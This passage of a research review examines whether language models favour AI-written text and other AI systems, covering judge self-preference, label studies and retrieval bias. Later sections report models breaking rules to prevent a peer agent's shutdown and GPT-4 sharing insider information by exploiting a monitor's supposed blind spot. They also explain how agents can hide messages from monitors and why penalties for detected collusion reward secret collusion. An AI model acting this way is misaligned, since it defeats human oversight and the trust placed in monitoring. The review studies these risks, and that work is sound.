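The method is also less convincing where no answer is simply right or wrong. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 appeared to disfavour their own summaries by about 18 to 23 points. But GPT-5 had decided which summaries were worse than the alternative, and a summary can be slightly or much worse. If the replacements tended to be worse by a smaller margin than the models' own summaries, even a fair judge would have rated them higher. The rerun weakens the original evidence for self-preference but is poor evidence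 that the two models are biased against their own summaries.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Yang's team then measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one regardless of which was shown first, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between two other models' answers.

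Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences about style, but it probably doesn't. When a judge compares answers from two other models, they could have counted either answer, so the baseline is roughly half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice when the order changes, whatever style it prefers. If every judge prefers LongCat's answers, LongCat will choose them more often than the baseline and seem biased towards itself. If most judges find Claude's answers too plain, Claude may choose them less often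 simply because it shares that preference. Separating taste from self-preference would require other judges' choices on the same pairs, which the generator effect in Żatuchin's equation captures.

The studies also disagree about how model size affects self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measured quality by the verdicts of other models, found less self-preference in larger models. Roytburg and colleagues found more of it in larger models, even after applying their control. It is also unclear whether letting a judge reason before it answers reliably reduces the bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced unjustified self-preference, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

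### Self-preference in hiring

The largest estimates come from the hiring study by Xu and colleagues, in which models chose between human-written résumé summaries and summaries they had written themselves. To calculate the bias, the researchers estimated a coefficient β for the effect of authorship while holding measurable features of the text constant, and converted it into the difference between the two selection rates:

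bias = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1).

Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68% to 92% in the October 2025 conference version of their study, and 67% to 82% for the larger models in the fuller text.

A comparison with human text can't separate self-preference from a general preference for machine-written text, so Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B compare their summaries with one another's. The pattern was much less consistent in these comparisons. DeepSeek and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's, by 28 and 39 points respectively.

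After Xu and colleagues controlled for features of the text, DeepSeek still favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. GPT-4o still favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and Llama showed little self-preference. When they used human annotators' judgements to measure quality instead, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. But there were few annotators, and the estimate for Llama against GPT-4o ranged from −22 to +47 points, so the analysis could have missed a substantial preference.

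The results also depended on how the models produced the text. In a second version, each model polished the human summary instead of writing a new one. Most models still preferred their own version to the human original, though less strongly. DeepSeek's bias against GPT-4o rose to 23.2 points, and Llama now showed a substantial one too. A stable preference for one's own text should not vary this much with how the text was produced.

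To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool held five candidates, with one human-written and one machine-written summary for each, and a model shortlisted four of the ten summaries for interview. Applicants with a summary by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. No pool included summaries by another model, so the simulation doesn't show whether applicants do better with the employer's model than with a different one.

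Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by adding two small Llama models as voters, chosen because small models seemed less able to recognise their own text. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 30%. But adding voters would have reduced the bias even if recognition played no part. Two extra voters choosing at random would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time, which alone would halve the bias to 41%, and would overturn its sound judgements just as often.

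### Favour within model families

Models might also favour text from other models by the same developer. This is hard to test with the data from Laurito and colleagues, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models that shared a developer. Żatuchin estimated a same-developer effect of −2.2 points for them, but the estimate is based on only two cells in each grid.

Two newer studies that Żatuchin summarises did find family effects. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni et al., 2026) tested four families of openly available models and never let a judge score its own output. Judges favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points after adjustment for differences between the families' text. *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp et al., 2026) tested nine judges and five generators on clinical questions, with physicians' judgements as the reference. In the GPT and Gemma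 families, judges favoured text from sibling models, by 6.6 points in one family and 11.5 in the other.

Żatuchin also re-analysed an experiment from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from existing documents and one written by a model. The models relied on their own passages 14.8 points more than the general effects predict, with p = 1/24, the lowest value possible with a grid of four models. But passages by a sibling model had almost as large an advantage as a model's own. A passage that a model writes also repeats the answer it would give without the passage, and a sibling trained on much the same material will often give the same answer.

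These family effects are the closest thing in this literature to in-group preference, though the groups are divided by developer, not into machines and people. The effects don't require loyalty to the developer. Models in a family tend to write alike and make the same mistakes, so a judge may rate a related model's answer highly for the same reasons it rates its own highly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) proposes, more specifically, that judges rate text higher when they would have been likely to write it themselves.

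### Mistaking the predictable for the good

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular language model. As the model reads, it gives each possible next word a probability (strictly, it works with pieces of words). For a text of N words to which it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to each word in a four-word phrase. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2, the same as if there were two equally likely options for each word. If the probabilities in a second phrase are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 8. The second phrase is less predictable, but it may well be more accurate or more interesting.

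A model usually generates words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to be predictable to it (low in perplexity). Text from another model in the same family is likely to be fairly predictable too, and text from an unrelated model may be more predictable than human writing. A judge that rates predictable text as better would therefore favour its own text most, then its family's, then other machine-written text, without identifying the source of any of it.

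*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight models and found significant self-preference in GPT-4, although nobody had told the judges which texts were their own. Wataoka and colleagues suggested familiarity as the cause. According to Żatuchin's summary, judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever had written it. *Beyond the Surface* adds two results that fit this explanation. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions, already showed self-preference. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

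But predictability doesn't explain everything. If it were the main cause of the product choices, each selector should have clearly preferred its own descriptions to other models', but Żatuchin's results allow for a preference of at most about four points. All five selectors also strongly favoured GPT-4's descriptions. Other models' text may be about as predictable to a model as its own, with only human text being less predictable. Or the selectors may have favoured GPT-4's way of describing products for some other reason. Measuring each description's perplexity for each selector could distinguish between these explanations.

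### Search models that learn the bias

Search provides some of the clearest evidence that a preference for machine-written text can arise without any social motive. A dense retriever is a model that converts a question and documents into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how closely their numbers match the question's. Earlier studies found that dense retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning.

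Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, studied when retrievers' bias toward LLM-generated text appears. They mixed each of two collections of human-written passages, one scientific and one general, with a version rewritten by Llama 2. They then scored how well each retriever ranked the right human-written passage and the right machine-written one. They measured bias as the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average, with positive values meaning that the retriever favoured human text.

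Before any training on labelled examples, the retrievers did not share a preference. One of them, Contriever, favoured human text by 19.9% on the scientific collection and 17.7% on the general one. Its developers then trained it on MS MARCO, a large human-written dataset that is standard for training search models. Even so, Contriever then favoured machine-written text, by 25.5% on the scientific collection and 22.6% on the general one.

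Training on other material could shift a retriever's preference in either direction. When Xion and Nejdl trained the original Contriever on the human version of the general collection, it favoured human text by 96.4%. When they used Llama 2's version, it favoured machine-written text by 49.7%. They warn of a feedback loop in which retrievers trained on a web full of machine-written text rank such text ever higher.

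Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers on two collections. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations favoured machine-written text in the top-ranked result. But in three of the eight, the retriever had favoured it more strongly before training, and training reduced or reversed the preference. These results are more mixed than Xion and Nejdl's conclusion that MS MARCO consistently shifts retrievers towards machine-written text. The effect of training clearly depends on the retriever's initial preference, and they could not say which features of the training text were responsible.

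Xion and Nejdl also tested whether perplexity explained the retrievers' choices. For each pair of passages, they checked whether the retriever gave the higher rank to the one it found more predictable. It did so about half the time or less, roughly what chance would produce, and 42.2% of the time for Contriever on the scientific collection. This is evidence against perplexity as the cause of the preference in search. The measurement may be imprecise, though, because they attached a ready-made word-prediction layer to retrievers whose internal workings had since changed in training.

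A retriever scores how well a passage matches a question, while a language model acting as a judge compares the merits of two texts, so predictability could still influence the judge. To apply Xion and Nejdl's approach to judges, researchers would test the same model before and after each training stage, using human-written and machine-written versions of the same text.

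## Do models favour other AI systems when they know who is human?

The preference for machine-written text could come from its style or predictability alone. Researchers can test for in-group preference more directly by telling a model who is human and who is an AI system, while keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the model's judgments must then come from the labels.

A model that prefers text labelled as AI-written may be responding to the quality it expects, not showing loyalty to other AI systems. A preference for text labelled as human-written doesn't rule out such loyalty, because a low opinion of machine writing could outweigh it, but it does show that any loyalty is too weak to decide the choice.

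### The same text under two labels

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. They asked 556 people and 13 language models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage fitted each style better. The judges saw no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, which presented GPT-4's passage as Queneau's.

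Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time, so they had no overall preference. They chose them 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a gain of 34.3 percentage points when the same passages were labelled as human-written. People shifted in the same direction, but only by 13.7 points. All 13 models favoured the human label, each more strongly than people did on average.

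The original labels were unevenly matched, because Queneau is a celebrated author and the AI's passage was described as "generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), and again with labels that praised only the AI ("written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human"). The models still favoured the human label by similar amounts.

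GPT-4's writing did not cause the effect either. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the human label added 25.8 points. Across the 196 pairings of judge and writer, the effect ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to 6.7 points in favour of the AI label, but few pairings favoured the AI label.

Every labelled choice was between one passage marked human and one marked AI, so the experiments can't show whether the models avoided the AI label or favoured the human one. Either way, a preference for AI systems as such would have produced the opposite result.

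One of Queneau's exercises, which bans the letter "e", suggests how strong the label's effect is. The English translation obeys the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labelled and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often with the human label (6 of 33, against 12 of 31 with the correct one), though those numbers are small.

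The models may not have noticed that the human broke the rule. Language models are bad at tasks involving individual letters, and some of the judges praised GPT-4's version for leaving out every "e". A judge that can't see the fault can rely only on the label and its general impression of the prose. This exercise may therefore show how much models rely on labels when they can't check the work, rather than how readily they excuse a human's mistakes.

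The reasons the models gave for their choices often changed with the label. In an exercise written in a Cockney accent, models called the human translation's phonetic spelling authentic when the labels were correct, but a caricature or nearly incomprehensible when the labels were swapped. They chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials when it was labelled correctly and in 35 of 39 when it was labelled as human.

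Across 5,846 pairs of judgements in the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice 32.5% of the time. Some reversals would happen by chance, but most went towards the human label. The net movement towards it was 25.8 points, so about 29% of the pairs moved towards it and about 3% moved away. Haverals and Martin warn that the models gave their reasons after choosing, so those reasons may not reveal how the models chose.

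### Are models more biased than people?

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran a similar test with only human judges. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared human writing with text from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama 3.1 model. They judged rewritten encyclopedia introductions for readability, news summaries for relevance and clarity, and persuasive paragraphs for how well they supported an argument.

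The workers misidentified the human-written text about half the time for the introductions and persuasive paragraphs, and 43% of the time for the summaries. Without labels, they slightly preferred the machine's text in all three tasks. When the texts were labelled, they strongly preferred whichever was labelled human.

The table compares the two studies. Each row shows how often judges chose the same texts under a human label and under an AI label.

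| Study | Judges | Texts | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | People | GPT-4's style exercises | 61.5% | 47.8% | 13.7 |
| Haverals and Martin | 13 models | GPT-4's style exercises | 64.1% | 29.8% | 34.3 |
| Haverals and Martin | 14 models | Style exercises by 14 models | 65.7% | 39.9% | 25.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | People | Human introductions | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 |
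| Zhu and colleagues | People | Human news summaries | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | People | Human persuasive paragraphs | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 |

Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human prejudice, since the label affected models 2.5 times as much as people. This conclusion is fair for their own task, where both groups judged the same passages, but the workers in the other study responded to labels about as strongly as the models did. The effect of a label probably depends on the task and on how carefully the person or model reads, so the 2.5 ratio is unlikely to hold in general.

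*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people and models both trusted identical content more when it was labelled as human-written.

The most likely explanation is that models learnt this attitude from people. Haverals and Martin suggest that it came from the training text and from the human preferences that developers use to refine their models. The training text seems the more likely source. People who rate answers usually compare two machine-written ones, so a dislike of AI authorship gives them little reason to prefer either. Human writing about AI, however, contains many complaints that machine prose is soulless.

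### Labels on newer models

The models that Haverals and Martin tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark, out of ten, the writing quality of four documents that Popov had written without AI help. Only the filename changed. It attributed the document to nobody, to a person called Sergey or Chen, or to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model marked every combination of document and filename 152 times.

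Popov compared the AI filenames with a group that combined "Sergey" and the file with no name. The AI filenames lowered the marks GPT-6.1 Sol gave by 0.09 and those Gemini 4 Argon gave by 0.20, but raised those Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave by 0.12. Popov describes Sonnet as preferring work labelled as an AI's to work labelled as a human's, which would make it the exception among the models so far.

But Popov's other results show that this comes from mixing the unnamed file into the comparison. Relative to the unnamed file, Sonnet's marks rose by 0.279 when the filename named a rival AI. They were 0.099 lower when it named Claude, which is still a rise of 0.180. The average rise for the three AI names is therefore

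(0.180 + 0.279 + 0.279)/3 = 0.246.

AI names raised Sonnet's marks by an average of 0.246, which is 0.123 more than the comparison group, so that group must average 0.123. Half of the group is the unnamed file, which is the baseline of zero, so the name "Sergey" must also have raised marks by 0.246. Sonnet gave higher marks to named documents, and on average it treated the AI names and "Sergey" alike. The same calculation puts the AI names 0.15 below "Sergey" for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.25 below for Gemini 4 Argon. None of the three models favoured AI authors over this human one.

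The label's effect varied widely between documents, which the averages don't show. Sonnet scored a segment of a popular book 0.56 lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored an economics exam answer 0.75 higher. In a small extra run, giving Sonnet the exam answer as an uploaded file, rather than as text in the prompt, turned the advantage of the Claude label into a disadvantage.

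The 152 repetitions measure the effect precisely on these four documents but provide little evidence about others, and a fifth document could easily change the pattern. Popov later ran a second study on 90 machine-written texts and found that models had some preference for their own text and that the effect of labels again depended on the document. The results suggest that a filename can change a mark unpredictably, which is a problem for anyone who uses models as graders, but not that models consistently favour other AI systems.

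### "Your own" against "another language model"

A label such as "Claude" identifies a model and also evokes its reputation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to disparage itself, but both models may simply have had a higher opinion of the Claude brand.

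Chae and colleagues gave ten models released by early 2026 a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, and each model repeatedly chose 20 as the best combination. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The study used no brand names, and because every model chose from the same sentences, none could recognise its own writing style.

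Without labels, the models showed no reliable preference for their own selections after Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and each judge's strictness. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, and described each one as either "your own selection" or coming from "another language model". Describing a selection as the judge's own raised the average score by 0.43 points, while the selection's actual source had no detectable effect.

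Eight of the ten judges scored selections 0.2 to 0.5 points lower under the label "another language model" than with no label. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed no reliable change. If models treated other AI systems as their in-group, the label should have raised scores, or at least not lowered them.

Chae and colleagues did not test a human label, so their experiment can't show whether the models would have rated a human's selection higher or lower still. It's also unclear whether the judges treated unlabelled selections as human work. If they did, they were penalising AI systems relative to people. If they made no assumption about the source, they may just have been treating other models as competitors.

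The preference for "your own" may not be simple favouritism either. In a follow-up on research proposals, the same label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, whereas favouritism should raise every score. This pattern looks more like the result of expectations about the proposals language models write, although that wouldn't explain why the label "another language model" didn't trigger the same expectations.

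Chae and colleagues also summarise work by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), who found that judges gave the most credit to text labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. An AI label did better than no information about the author in that ranking but worse in the story experiment, so its effect compared with no label seems to depend on the task. In studies that compared AI and human labels, the human label mostly did better.

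### Which "we" do models learn?

Models could still have a general tendency to divide the world into "us" and "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. A model showed in-group solidarity if its "We are" sentences were positive more often than its "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences were negative more often than its "We are" sentences.

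Fifty-six of the models could simply continue the opening words, and all but four of these showed solidarity. Taking them together, the odds that a sentence was positive were 93% higher if it began with "We are", and the odds that it was negative were 115% higher if it began with "They are". (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures are larger than the differences in the share of sentences.)

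Sentences people had written on the web showed the same pattern, with differences of 68% and 70%. For 44 of the models, solidarity was statistically indistinguishable from the human average, which suggests that the models were largely reproducing how people write about their own groups and others.

Hu and colleagues then showed that the training text influenced how strongly the models expressed the bias. When they trained several small models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the differences grew to 361% for solidarity and 550% for hostility. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the partisan posts before training GPT-2, its bias stayed about as low as before or fell further.

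In the example sentences that Hu and colleagues print, "we" refers to humans and never to AI systems. One model writes as a group of talented young people, and another as a company apologising to a customer. After training on partisan posts, a model wrote as a Republican or a Democrat. The researchers measured the tone of the sentences but did not count which groups "we" referred to, so it may refer to AI systems in sentences they did not print.

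This is good evidence that models learn the language of group loyalty, but it weakens the case that they apply it to AI systems by default. GPT-2 easily adopted a Republican or Democratic voice, which shows that "we" can mean whatever group the text or the prompt supplies. A model trained on many stories in which machines call themselves "we" might use the word for machines just as readily, though Hu and colleagues did not test this.

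Models trained to follow instructions or match human preferences were generally less biased than models trained only to predict text. The assistants people use have had this further training, so the results for text-prediction models probably exaggerate how partisan an assistant would sound. These results are also weak evidence of how models behave, since a model may write a proud sentence about "us" and still divide money fairly.

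### Dividing points with humans

The allocation experiment by Wang and colleagues measures behaviour, although only in a simulation. Its agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group described as human in the instructions. The agents chose among 13 ways of dividing points. Option 7 was the midpoint, and lower-numbered options favoured the agent's own group. In one version, option 1 gave 19 points to the member of the agent's own group and took 14 from the outsider.

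In that version, when agents divided points between the two groups of agents, their choices averaged 2.84. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' choices were close to the middle. When the other group was human, the average was 6.95, almost exactly neutral. Two other versions, which made favouritism more harmful to the outsider, showed the same pattern with a smaller bias between groups of agents.

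The design makes it hard to say whether the agents treated "AI" as their group. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and their profiles described them as pupils at a boarding school. According to its instructions, an agent that favoured another member of Group A was favouring a fellow pupil. In the comparison with humans, it may have been unclear to the agents whether they were supposed to be AIs or human pupils.

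Wang and colleagues found that the agents' restraint depended on believing that the others were human. When the researchers led them to think that these "humans" were simulated, the favouritism returned, in some cases as strongly as between groups of agents. The researchers call this a bias against humans, but the agents believed these participants were simulated and treated them much as they had treated other agents.

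An agent that mistakes a real person for a program may still treat that person worse, which is a reason to make sure that agents know when they are dealing with people. But the result suggests that these agents treat AI systems worse than humans unless the systems belong to the same small group as the agents, and this is hard to reconcile with loyalty to AI systems in general.

### How much do models value AI systems?

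The best-known evidence that models do favour other AI systems comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain humans.

They didn't ask GPT-4o for these valuations directly. They showed models pairs of short descriptions of the world (such as one in which AI systems gain the right to own property) and asked which they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" as an answer. By repeating each question with the options in both orders, they estimated how often a model preferred each outcome. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x), which measures how much the model values it, and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much that value fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

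P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability. The probability is one half when the two averages are equal, and it approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, the model's preferences are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent in this sense.

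To compare the value of different people and systems, they varied the quantity of each good in the question and fitted a curve to the utilities. For N units of a good X, the curve is

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where a and b are numbers fitted separately for each good. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. Suppose that a is 1 for two goods, and that b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, the model values one unit of the first as much as ten units of the second. Mazeika and colleagues call this the exchange rate.

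The same method found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. These rankings are not good evidence that GPT-4o, an American company's model, is loyal to Japan or Pakistan. It may have learnt to associate countries with need or blame, or its answers may have little to do with how it would act. Either explanation could also apply to how it values AI systems.

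The finding about other AI systems is also narrow, because a model can rate them above certain humans and still rate them below most. Mazeika and colleagues report elsewhere that models are hostile to some specific individuals, and a model could easily rate an AI system above a person it rates very low. The stronger claim, that GPT-4o values itself above an ordinary American, is about self-interest and doesn't extend to other AI systems.

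A fair comparison between a person and an AI system also needs a unit that means the same thing for both. The researchers expressed wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a health economics measure in which one unit is a year of life in full health. It isn't clear what a healthy year would be for a language model, so GPT-4o had to interpret the question somehow.

Another test by Mazeika and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether models favour AI systems that resemble them. They scored outcomes in which an AI system reproduces by multiplying the copy's similarity to the model by how much the outcome helps the copy spread. The scores had a moderate positive correlation with the models' preferences, and the correlation exceeded 50% for some models. This would fit a preference for similar systems, though Mazeika and colleagues call the result preliminary.

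All these results come from stated choices between hypothetical worlds, so the model's answer affects no one. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predicted open-ended answers, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. The utilities are therefore not just an artefact of the two-letter format, but these answers were hypothetical too.

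In Chen's allocation games, newer models had actual points to divide and split them nearly evenly in live play. Neither Chen's experiment nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would give up something of its own to help another AI system when doing so would leave a human worse off. The exchange rates are presented as measuring that kind of trade, so an experiment with real consequences would be the natural way to check them.

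### Protecting a peer

Potter and colleagues (2026) found that language models sometimes depart from their task to prevent another agent's shutdown, and do so more often for an agent they have worked well with before. This peer protection seems much more like solidarity than a preference for certain prose does, because a model in these tests breaks a rule to benefit another AI system without any obvious gain to itself.

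But people also bend rules for colleagues, and a model that has learnt from human text might do so for anyone it has worked well with. It is therefore important to test whether a model protects a human colleague in the same way. Other researchers did this in an independent replication posted on an online forum. They gave each model the same record of past cooperation and changed only whether the colleague was an AI agent facing shutdown or a human employee facing dismissal.

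Across the four models tested, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between AI and human colleagues. The models had evidently distinguished between the two, since a separate model that read their reports recognised the human colleague as a person in at least 99.8% of cases and the AI colleague as an AI system in at least 95.7%. The replication also confirmed, on five models, that models generally protected a colleague more when their working history with that colleague was better.

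This fits Chen's finding that the history of play influenced agents more than their group labels did. An agent seems to respond to how another party has behaved, much as a person would, and it may not matter much whether that party is human. If so, loyalty to AI systems doesn't cause peer protection, though peer protection is still a problem for anyone who relies on one agent to supervise another.

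The replication is not strong enough to establish this. It is a forum post, and its sample sizes are small and inconsistently reported. The main text gives 50 runs per condition, and an appendix table gives 100. If two groups of 50 runs both had a misconduct rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be about 20 percentage points, or about 14 with 100 runs in each. A model could therefore protect AI colleagues noticeably more than human ones without the difference being statistically significant.

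The researchers did not show that the two rates were equivalent. To do so, they would have had to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible and then rule out anything larger. They also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge some kinds of misconduct, and checked only 50 of its judgments by hand. Their results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the original results by more than 20 points. They suspect that changes in the model or its settings caused this.

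Protecting AI and human colleagues equally might still be troubling. Most people would probably consider a human colleague's livelihood a better reason to bend a rule than a program's continued operation, and the replicators ask whether models attribute too much moral standing to other agents. They also tested the AI and human cases in separate runs, so equal rates would not show which colleague a model would sacrifice if it could save only one.

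## Can models pass each other hidden messages, and do they do so unasked?

Agents that break their instructions together usually have to communicate, and if someone reads their messages, they also have to hide what they are saying. Steganography hides the fact that a message exists, while encryption only makes the message unreadable.

The usual set-up of sender, receiver and monitor comes from a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons published in the 1980s, in which two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads every letter. In experiments on AI, language models often play all three parts.

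Models in such an experiment may hide messages because researchers told them to, or rewarded them for something that required it. If a model hid messages without such an instruction or reward, that would be much stronger evidence that it tends to do so.

### How well can a message hide?

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring how far text that carries a hidden message differs statistically from ordinary text. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The divergence between them is

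D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible text. A scheme is ε-secure if this divergence is at most ε, which is measured in units called nats. If ε is zero, the two kinds of text have identical statistics, and a monitor that sees only the text can do no better than guess.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses a result called Pinsker's inequality to turn ε into a limit on any monitor. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that δ ≤ √(ε/2). If ε is 0.02, δ is at most √0.01 = 0.1. When half of all texts carry a message, a monitor is right with a probability of at most

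(1 + δ)/2 = 0.55.

Suppose hidden messages leave only one trace. Ordinary letters open with "Dear" 50% of the time, and letters with a hidden message do so 40% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.02. The warden's best rule is to suspect any letter without "Dear". This rule correctly classifies 60% of letters with a message and 50% of those without one, or 55% overall if the two kinds are equally common.

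A warden that must keep false alarms to 1% would catch at most 11% of hidden messages, because the share it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ. But evidence accumulates over a long correspondence. If the letters are independent, their divergences add up, so 50 letters at 0.02 each give a total of 1. This raises the limit on the warden's accuracy from 55% to about 85%, though a real warden might not reach it.

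Computer scientists have designed schemes in which ε is exactly zero. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* that these schemes need a resource only the sender and receiver share, such as a secret key. Two agents that have never been in contact would first have to find such a resource.

Cachin's measure is hard to apply to language models because it requires knowing what ordinary text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that for a model's written reasoning this is circular, since collecting innocent examples means already knowing which ones hide something. They propose measuring how useful the text is to different readers instead. One reader is the receiver, and the other is a "sentinel", a model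 of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel),

where I is how much the text improves a reader's score on some task. If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 25% to 75% and the sentinel's from 25% to 35%, the gap is 50 − 10 = 40 points. The result depends on choosing a task to which the hidden content is relevant, and on having a sentinel that really is as capable as the receiver.

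### Hidden messages on request

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of hidden messaging between language models. It defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. The collusion is secret when the agents use steganography to make their exchange look harmless. This definition is about behavior and doesn't require any loyalty between the agents.

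Motwani and colleagues separately tested the skills that hidden messaging requires. Without discussing it, GPT-4 and a copy of itself chose the same simple method about 56% of the time, but the same complex method only about 16% of the time. GPT-4 encoded and decoded text accurately 92% of the time with a common computer encoding and 54% with an elementary cipher, but it could not carry out modern encryption without tools. In a full test with a sender, a receiver and an overseer, GPT-4 coordinated without detection about 26% of the time.

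The study tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Larger models generally did better, sometimes with sudden jumps, and scores on several of the skills closely tracked scores on general benchmarks. The more capable models were better at hiding messages, but size may not have been the cause, because the models also differed in age, developer and training data. Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable of advanced steganography and that monitoring would probably contain the risk.

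Later models showed more ability in tests, but it was still uneven. According to Anwar and colleagues, work from 2025 showed that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but became less reliable as the text grew more complex.

The models were following instructions, so these results measure capability, not propensity. But Motwani and colleagues also describe a case where GPT-4 broke an instruction not to share insider information about a company. It first refused to use the information to give a user investment advice, then did so once the prompt supplied common ground with the user that the monitor supposedly lacked. This is some evidence of a propensity to hide messages from a monitor, though GPT-4 was helping a human user who had asked for advice, not another AI system.

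### When hiding a message pays

Motwani and colleagues also explain why agents might collude secretly without any intention to deceive. Suppose agents score 6 points for working honestly and 10 for colluding, but lose 8 if a monitor detects the collusion. Open collusion then earns only 2 points, while secret collusion earns the full 10. Training that rewards the highest score will favour secret collusion if the agents discover it. A developer could create such incentives accidentally by penalising only the misconduct that a monitor can detect.

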